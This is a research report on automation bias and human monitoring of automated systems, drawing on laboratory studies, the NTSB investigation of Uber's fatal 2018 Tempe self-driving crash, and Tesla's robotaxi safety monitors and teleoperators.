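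Skitka's group counted two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the aid when the gauges or map contradict it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how often students missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Half of the 80 students had the aid. It failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, of which students followed an average of 3.92. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

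The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. They estimated the aid's reliability at around 81%, when it was 94%. But those who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Since the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

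In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. They told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Other groups were accountable for a narrower part of the job, such as keeping the target centered, and a comparison group was not accountable for anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. So it matters what the monitor is accountable for, since a test driver whose manager asks only about the smoothness of the ride has a reason to attend to smoothness.

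Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights, and making some of them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more. But that comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also already have a strong sense of duty that an experimenter can do little to increase.

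There is little later evidence. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's use of automation, both about supervising it. Most accountability experiments are short, and he notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, which is a large gap in the evidence for people who monitor a system every working day.

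Wilkins ran an experiment in which 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner and no authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts and got different scores. But people who think nobody is recording their results may not try very hard, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of expecting an interview in an ordinary job.

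Telling people that they are responsible for a decision does not seem to be enough to make them check an AI system's output more thoroughly. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some got only general information about the system. Others also read that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check the dashboard's recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more chose better applicants. The statement about responsibility did not increase checking.

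Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being ready to explain one's conduct to somebody. This distinction may explain the different results. Skitka's students expected to have to justify themselves, whereas people told "you are responsible" may never have to explain themselves to anyone. The tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. Still, it suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from a line in a job description that makes the monitor responsible for safety.

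### An order to check

Skitka's NASA report also describes the closest thing to a direct test of a clearer duty. She had 48 students fly alone and another 96 fly in pairs, again with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong directives. She told some crews that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others that they must check every one. A third group got the same order and an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each directive.

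| What the crews learned | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

The explanation made a statistically reliable difference, but the on-screen reminder and the change from "could" to "must" did not. With about 32 crews in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the stricter wording. Even crews that received the explanation followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

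Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the instructions reduced them. The likely reason for the difference is that a wrong directive appears on the screen at a particular moment, which gives the student a cue to remember the rule and look at the gauges. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so the student has to be looking already. If so, an employer can write a useful rule for responding to the system's directives, but will find it much harder to write one that helps monitors catch events the system misses.

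Adding a second person did not help either. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and made all the responses, while the co-pilot helped to monitor and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in an aviation psychology journal that teams and individuals were equally likely to miss events and to follow bad directives. Skitka mentions a companion study with real pilots in which automation bias also persisted.

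One possible cause is social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes when they shared the job. In Skitka's own experiment, the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, and both crew members were responsible for monitoring everything. She did not test pairs in which each person was solely responsible for certain gauges. Her result is therefore weak evidence about Uber's decision to cut its test crews from two operators to one, which also changed how the work was divided.

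### Specific goals

"Watch the system carefully" is a version of "do your best", an instruction that psychologists have compared with more exact ones for decades. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed this research in 2002 and found that people with a specific, difficult goal consistently outperform people told to do their best. They attribute this to "do your best" having no outside standard, so people decide for themselves what is good enough. Latham had seen this among logging truck drivers, who loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight when told to do their best. Within a few months of being given a goal of 94%, they were loading more than 90%.

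An employer can't measure the faults a monitor misses the way it can weigh a truck, though. It can set a goal for something countable, such as opening the original file in one case out of ten, but the monitor might then open the files without reading them. Inserting test targets, like the fake weapons used at airports, avoids this problem.

Specific goals can also narrow what people look for. In 1990 Barry Staw and Richard Boettger gave students a paragraph with mistakes in both grammar and content. Students given the goal of correcting one kind of mistake were less likely to fix both than students told to do their best. This is a serious drawback for monitors of AI systems, because those systems can fail in new ways. A good instruction probably needs to name the known faults and explicitly allow the monitor to report anything else that looks wrong.

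### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested clear instructions in a setting much closer to a safety driver's job. In three experiments, 106 drivers rode on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation that still needed supervision. After about 30 uneventful minutes, the car ahead pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to step in.

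The researchers varied how they kept drivers engaged. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers also gave explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise. Despite these measures, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

The drivers who crashed were awake and were not using their phones. Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to wrong expectations, because the drivers saw the object but did not grasp that they had to act. The instructions had warned them that the car might fail, but half an hour of faultless driving had given them good reason to expect it to cope. Most drivers avoided the obstacle, and the instructions may have helped some of them, but more than a quarter crashed even though they had been told to supervise and were physically doing so.

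The drivers' problem was partly deciding when to intervene. For the first second or two, a car that is going to brake by itself looks the same as one that is about to hit something, so a driver who waits to be sure may brake too late. The instruction to "supervise and intervene if necessary" doesn't resolve this, because it leaves open how long to wait. A stricter rule might be to brake whenever the car has not begun to slow by a certain distance from an obstacle. That would cause some needless braking, and drivers would probably have to practice it on a track, because what they learn from experience with the car can override a half-minute briefing.

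### When agreeing costs less than overriding

A monitor may understand exactly what has gone wrong and still approve the output. Suppose that an override takes ten minutes of paperwork and an uncorrected error loses the employer an hour. The employer should want an override whenever the chance of an error is above one in six. But if the monitor bears only a tenth of that loss, or six minutes, she will save time by approving everything, even outputs she knows are wrong. Conscience and professional pride give her reasons to override, but the employer is relying on them to make up for a badly designed job.

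Fear of blame, like paperwork, can make people more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom a risk-scoring tool rated as low or moderate risk, though judges could override the default by giving a reason. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the protection from blame that the recommendation gives judges. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the default is easier to defend than one who chose leniency alone.

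However, Megan Stevenson, who studied the same law in 2018, found that its effects on bail eroded as judges returned to their old habits, despite having to give a reason. These judges were experienced officials with secure authority and strong views. A contractor who reviews AI outputs for an hourly wage has less protection and may find the requirement to give a reason more intimidating.

Doctors have reason to worry about being held liable if they override an AI system. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, people held the physician less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if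 an AI tool had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. A radiologist who knows this may order another scan even when she believes the AI's alarm is false.

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary an overseer's instructions, authority or responsibility, and none seems to have compared a clear mandate with a vague one over a long watch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues, is one of the closest. It tested what happens when disagreeing with an AI system takes more work. In a data-labeling task, 2,784 people reviewed the system's suggestions, and some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. Those people put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. This result may support the graders in the German workshops who separated finding errors from fixing them, since a monitor who can report a fault with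 one click and leave the repair to a colleague has less reason to ignore it.

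## Uber's safety drivers and the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whose job was to take over when the system made a mistake, sat behind the wheel. Equipment in the car recorded what the software did and where the driver was looking, so investigators could compare her behavior with her written duties almost second by second.

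The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, examined the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account. Uber's self-driving division had 40 test cars, 16 supervisors and 254 safety drivers in Tempe, and called the drivers "vehicle operators". The car that killed Herzberg was on an 11.2-mile loop through the city that the division's cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

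### The operator's written duties

Once an operator had switched on the driving system, Uber's procedures required her to:

- watch the road and the system's operation
- hover with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake
- take over in an emergency to avoid a collision
- report unusual events, on the road or in the system's behavior, on a tablet in the center of the dashboard

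The operator could step in without permission, and could end automated driving at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. Her training had lasted at least three weeks. Trainees practiced on a closed course, spotting motorized dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They then had to pass a written test and a driving test. Uber's operators had a more detailed mandate than the Polish employment advisers.

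The least clear part of the operators' mandate was when to take over. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document on how Uber ran its tests, states that the person in the driver's seat had to be ready to take control for any reason, such as the car running a red light, drifting into another lane or leaving its route. But according to the final report, Uber expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and not because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. An operator could hardly tell an imminent collision from a system error in time. While the car was moving, her tablet showed the route and the car's movement, so she had to judge the danger mainly by looking at the road.

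### How two jobs became one

When the operator in the Tempe crash joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. The "pilot" in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over. The "co-pilot" sat beside the pilot, noted anything unusual on a laptop, called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base. Operators trained for both positions.

In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. It had installed the dashboard tablets, which made recording events simpler, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both jobs. With one operator per car, Uber could also put more cars on the road. The operator in the crash had begun her training as a co-pilot and switched to working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

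The NTSB accepted that the tablet made recording easier, but concluded that the lone operator still had more to do than before and occasionally had to look away from the road to do it. Uber also no longer had a second person in the car to watch the road and, by being there, remind the driver of her responsibilities.

Moving from two operators per car to one probably also weakened enforcement of Uber's rules. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and managers usually checked the video from inside a car only after someone reported a possible violation. An operator working alone had no colleague in the car to notice and report phone use.

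It is less certain that a second person would have saved Herzberg. Skitka's flight-simulator pairs did no better than individuals. Uber's pairs might have been more effective because they had divided the work, but the co-pilot's job involved looking at a laptop.

### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, at night on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, well away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data and video.

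| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her | Looking down |
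| 1.2 | Classification returns to bicycle, now directly in the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the system off | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked Herzberg throughout but never correctly predicted where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an "other" object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would probably continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives, so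 Uber was relying on its operators to make up for a known weakness in the software.

Uber had also programmed what it called action suppression. When the system detected a hazard that required very hard or sudden braking, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. If the danger remained after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

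The final report makes clear that the system did not alert the operator when suppression began, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as warning her at that point. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, when she was already looking at the road. In effect, Uber had left the most urgent decision to the operator without telling her that it was hers to make.

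The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car was coming out of a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their own lane, so even a careful operator might have missed her at first. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on a straight road and Herzberg had just entered the next lane, where an attentive driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

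There was enough light to see Herzberg. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the same car toward a colleague who stood by the road in dark clothes with a bicycle. He saw his colleague from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an operator on an ordinary run would probably have noticed Herzberg later than that. Still, the radar first detected her when she was only 350 feet away.

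### Where the operator was looking

The operator looked down toward the bottom of the center console for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

Records from a video service show that her account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the impact. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

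The vigilance decrement explains little of the driver's distraction. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and video shows her looking at and handling something in the console before the car reached a public road. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had supervised the system for 152 hours in total.

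The operator did respond when the system alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, while the show was streaming, it warned her that it was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and switched the system back on. Like Skitka's students, she had trouble when the system failed to alert her to an event in time. An operator who has learned that the car usually alerts her when she needs to take over may feel safe looking away, though nobody can know whether this operator reasoned that way.

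### What stood behind the written duties

Uber explicitly banned operators from using handheld devices while driving, and managers went over the policy during the first week of training. Posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe stated that phone use was "not allowed in the left seat". The operator in the crash had signed a general promise to follow the driving policies, but Uber had no signed copy of the separate phone policy.

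The company did much less to find out whether operators followed the rules. Every car had a camera facing the driver, and Uber said managers reviewed videos at random. But it admitted that these checks were infrequent, and it kept records only when a manager found a violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and her supervisor did not report watching any.

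Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, even though its rules treated phone use at the wheel as a critical violation that led to dismissal. Managers rarely checked, and mostly did so after a report, so the true number is probably much higher. But even 18 cases were enough for Uber to see that the ban alone was not keeping operators' eyes on the road.

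Uber's bonuses didn't help keep operators attentive. They rewarded professionalism, collaboration and what Uber called initiative and ownership, all of which a supervisor could judge without knowing how much of a shift an operator spent watching the road. The operator in the crash received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017. Skitka's students were more careful when they were held accountable, but Uber rarely asked its operators to account for their attention.

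Responsibilities higher up were much vaguer than the operators' own. The division had no safety plan setting out which departments and staff were responsible for assessing risk. It also had no dedicated safety manager for road testing, so the head of operations did that job too, without experience in safety management. Instead of a plan, staff had Uber's corporate values, which, according to IEEE Spectrum, included "We have a bias for action and accountability". The operator knew that she was supposed to watch the road, but nobody was specifically responsible for assessing whether one person could keep doing so for a whole shift.

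### Did an unclear mandate cause the crash?

There is only weak evidence that an unclear explanation of the operator's job caused the crash. Uber had told her to watch the road, trained her to expect jaywalkers and banned her from using a phone. She knew how to take over from the AI system and had done so earlier in the trip. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. Clearer instructions would probably not have changed the outcome.

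The operator in Tempe was looking at the console, so she wasn't applying any threshold for intervening. The conflicting accounts of when to intervene could have mattered with an operator who was watching the road. Such an operator might have seen Herzberg in the next lane and waited for the car to slow, because it usually did. If she believed she should step in only when a collision was imminent, she might have used up most of the 2 to 4 seconds she had. The test-track drivers studied by Victor and colleagues did something similar when they crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

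The stronger criticism of the mandate is that it gave one person too many tasks. The operator had to scan the road, hold her hands and foot in an uncomfortable position, look out for software faults and record them on a screen. Recording did not distract her in the final seconds before the crash, since she had no event to record. Combining the tasks probably did harm by taking a colleague out of the car and by giving operators a legitimate reason to look down at the dashboard, which could make a glance at a phone easier to excuse.

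Poor enforcement comes closer to explaining what happened. A manager who watched a few random minutes of video from each operator every week would have had a good chance of catching the operator in the crash if she often looked down for a third of a trip. But the NTSB doesn't know how she behaved on her 73 earlier runs, and this trip may have been unusual.

The most serious fault was that Uber's design relied on the operator without evidence that anyone could do what it required. Uber assumed that an attentive operator would brake during the second when the system held off braking. Its training could show that a new operator reacted well to a dummy on a closed course, where she expected obstacles, but not how she would react after 152 hours of supervising a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

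The car, a Volvo XC90, came with a factory system that warned of collisions and braked automatically for pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the true benefit may have been smaller, but with the system on, the car would not have depended entirely on an operator who had stopped watching the road.

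The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

### What Uber changed

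Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

Uber again put two people in every car, now called mission specialists, and separated their duties so that nobody had to drive and take notes at the same time. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in emergencies. The one in the passenger seat recorded events on the tablet and served as a second monitor. An outside consultancy that audited the company's safety culture had also urged managers to give every position a complete, up-to-date job description, which suggests that some descriptions were missing, incomplete or out of date.

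A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the safety driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The supervisor watched the video and decided whether to act. The old checks had depended on a manager choosing to look. Uber described the system to the NTSB as a coaching tool.

Gaze alerts would very likely have caught the operator in Tempe, but they can't show whether a driver understands what she is looking at. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to address this by comparing the direction of a driver's head with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. Seven people took turns supervising a vehicle over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. At one busy junction, the method rated attention as low on 10 laps and regular on 15, and the researchers reported that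 attention fell as people grew used to the technology. The study was small, and the method tracks heads rather than eyes. It also could not tell whether a driver who had turned toward a pedestrian was ready to brake.

After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours of driving per shift, with a required break after two. Previously, they could drive for up to ten hours, with a required break after at most four and a half. The new limits fit research on sustained attention much better, although two hours is still longer than many of the laboratory sessions in which people's detection of signals declined. The Tempe crash happened within the first hour of driving, so the new limits would not have prevented it.

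Operators now had to sign the phone and disciplinary policies separately. Recruits received at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a test car on public roads. Any employee with a safety concern could ask for testing to stop. Uber moved operator training out of the operations department and into a new safety department.

Uber's engineers made the car less dependent on the operator. They dropped action suppression, allowed the system to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's collision protection on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the simulated car started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

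Uber made these changes together and then tested on a much shorter, slower route, so we cannot tell from them which part of the old arrangement did the most harm. The NTSB concluded that the addition of a second operator and gaze monitoring "begins to address" the failures in oversight. In his blog post *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), the engineer Philip Koopman welcomed Uber's detailed account of the new role, but noted that supervising a self-driving system becomes harder as the system improves. A company whose supervision works for its current software may therefore have to change it as the software improves.

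### Guidance for test drivers

In 2015, SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, published guidelines for testing self-driving prototypes, including how to train and oversee the people inside. Uber could draw on these guidelines in 2018, but they were voluntary.

In November 2019, days before the NTSB adopted its report, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) issued more specific guidance. The industry group had formed that April, and its members included Ford, General Motors and Toyota. Its best practice, AVSC (2019), covers the selection of test drivers, basic driver training, training on the automated system, first drives on public roads and periodic re-evaluation. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, under this guidance the test driver's only responsibility is to operate the vehicle safely. This conflicts with Uber's 2017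 merger of roles, which had made the same person responsible for collecting data.

SAE International incorporated the consortium's text into its J3018 guidance in December 2020 and raised the document's status from an information report to a recommended practice. That edition is still current. It applies only to tests with a driver in the vehicle and excludes remote driving. The consortium published separate guidance on training remote assistants in August 2026.

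In 2022 Waymo, which runs robotaxis, published a fatigue risk management framework for its test drivers that covers preventing fatigue, monitoring drivers for it and reducing the risk when it occurs. The framework goes well beyond Uber's only communication on fatigue at the time of the crash, a memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment. But fatigue is only part of the problem. The operator in Tempe was rested, as far as the NTSB could tell, so checks for sleepiness alone would not have identified a problem.

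Guidance has little effect unless someone checks that companies follow it. The AVSC reported that in 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the self-driving developer Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Such an audit can establish that a company has sound procedures, but the Tempe case suggests that someone should also review the videos of drivers.

States can also set conditions on testing. After the crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance asking developers for a plan to deal with tired or inattentive operators. Developers testing above 25 mph had to use a second operator or give a lone operator enhanced training. The permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state obtained one and put two people in their cars. Arizona had made no such changes by the time the NTSB reported, so another company could still have tested there with one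 operator, as Uber had.

### Who took the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had looked down at work messages on a company phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

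Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had limited control over what happened. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier disasters, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

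Much of the Tempe case fits her argument. Uber's managers removed the second operator, its engineers switched off Volvo's braking and restricted their own system's braking, and the only person to face a criminal conviction was an hourly worker. The NTSB's wording may encourage the same view. The agency does not assign fault, but Green argues in a self-published critique of the investigation that terms such as "probable cause" and "contributing factor" imply blame anyway. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, put more emphasis on the company. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by an organization that did not put safety first.

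Vasquez, however, was streaming a television show. She started it before the drive, against a rule she knew, and Sterz and colleagues' example of an overseer whose mind cannot help wandering does not excuse that. Her control was also not limited in the way Elish describes, since she had a working brake pedal and, by the NTSB's estimate, enough time to use it. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers argued, Uber would bear more of the responsibility because of how it had organized the job, but she would still have been looking away from a road she was supposed to watch.

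Vasquez can be blamed for this without excusing Uber. The company had caught 18 operators using their phones in the year before the crash, yet it still sent operators out alone in a car that would wait a full second for them to brake.

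## Safety monitors and remote assistants in Tesla and Waymo robotaxis

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each of its test cars. Companies that run robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry the public, have since moved people out of the driver's seat and then out of the car. When Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor rode in each car. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, carries passengers with no employee on board. Both companies also have office staff who help the cars remotely. A remote assistant responds to a car's requests for information or suggests a path, while a teleoperator drives the car directly. Waymo's remote staff only assist, except with one tool that they have used only in training, while Tesla's may assist or drive.

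### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla's ordinary driver-assistance software requires a driver ready to take over. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* reports that Tesla moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat for the Austin service. With this change, the system counted as a higher level of automation, so the cars fell under different crash-reporting rules.

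Press accounts of two later crashes disagree about where the safety monitors sat. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts them in the passenger seat, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel. The crash narratives that Tesla files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, mention only that a monitor was present. The passenger seat is more likely because it fits ArenaEV's account of the service.

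TechSpot and the blog dshr (2026), which quotes the news site Electrek, both mention a kill switch. A monitor could use it to stop the car, but from the passenger seat she could not reach the pedals and would have had trouble steering around anything. Because she has less control than Uber's operator had, and a sudden stop in moving traffic can cause a crash, she has more need of a rule about when to use the switch.

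Tesla has described its remote staff in much more detail than its safety monitors. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who was investigating remote operators, Tesla wrote that remote staff help only when the car or a rider requests it. In two Austin crashes, however, the safety monitor had requested help. Markey's questions were about remote staff, so Tesla had no duty to describe the monitor's job to him, but its account of who may request help still omitted monitors.

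*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reprints shortened versions of Tesla's 17 crash narratives from that period. A monitor was in the car during every crash. By Alvarez's labels, other road users caused eight of the crashes, mostly by running into a stopped Tesla. Teleoperators were driving in two. In the remaining seven, the car hit something while driving itself, usually at low speed. One reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mph, another hit a parked tow truck with its left mirror at 4 mph, and a third drove into a metal chain at a parking lot entrance at 6 mph.

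Monitors are supposed to prevent crashes like these. Tesla did not explain whether the monitors saw the pole, the truck or the chain, or whether they reached for the switch. They may have trusted the car to stop, as some of Victor and colleagues' test-track drivers did. Or they may have had a poor view, since a person in the right-hand seat can't easily judge the gap beside the left mirror. The reports also leave out crashes that monitors prevented, so the seven failures can't show how well monitors did overall.

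Tesla has since removed most of its in-car monitors. In May 2026 it had fewer than 100 robotaxis in Texas, and fewer than half of them appeared to run without a monitor, according to WIRED. By August the Austin fleet seemed to be running without any monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). On November 2, Fort Worth became the seventh city with no monitor in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) also lists San Antonio among the cities Tesla serves, and notes that drivers still supervise the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's rules. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could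 drive it in an emergency.

### Three crashes with a teleoperator driving

In July 2025 a Tesla stopped at the side of an Austin street and would not move forward, so the monitor asked for help. A teleoperator took control, sped up, turned left across the street, drove over a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. WIRED reports that the monitor had minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) contains Tesla's account of the second crash, in January 2026. A car was driving straight along an Austin street when the monitor asked for help with navigation. Once the car had stopped, a teleoperator took over and drove it straight at about 9 mph into a temporary barricade at a construction site. The barricade scraped the front left fender and tire.

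NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) describes the third crash, in May 2026. A Tesla had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. While a remote operator was helping it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. None of the three cars had a passenger, and Tesla's report on the Houston crash does not mention a monitor.

In the two Austin crashes, the monitor correctly noticed a problem and called someone. After the call, she was watching a teleoperator instead of the software. She could not see this colleague, who might have known less than she did about what was in front of the car. If she still had her kill switch, she could presumably have used it, but Tesla has not explained whether she was supposed to, or whether the teleoperator had taken over responsibility for the car along with the controls.

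Either arrangement could work if both people knew about it. Without a rule, the monitor may assume that the teleoperator has seen the fence, while the teleoperator assumes that the monitor would stop the car if anything were wrong. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk in their hiring example. The monitor and teleoperator also have very little time to sort this out, because a car moving at 8 mph covers nearly 12 feet a second and can cross a two-lane street in two or three seconds.

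The limits on teleoperators are clearer. Tesla wrote to Markey that they may drive a car only after all other actions have failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Normally they give advice, change the route or move the car a short distance forward or back. If the same rules applied in 2025, both Austin crashes happened within the 10 mph limit, which makes a crash less severe but doesn't help an operator see a barricade.

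It is also unclear what the teleoperators could see. Tesla told Markey that its cars send video and audio and that the system checks the quality of the connection, but it did not describe the camera views or say how long the delay was. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED that the Austin crashes raise questions about the delay and about the coverage and resolution of the operator's view. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters even at these speeds, because a car going 9 mph travels about four feet in that time, before the operator has begun to react to anything on the screen. At 2 mph it travels less than a foot.

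The Houston crash probably had more to do with the remote operator's view than with delay. Delay matters little at 2 mph, and Tesla described the stump as "hidden". A driver in the car could have got out and walked across the grass before driving over it.

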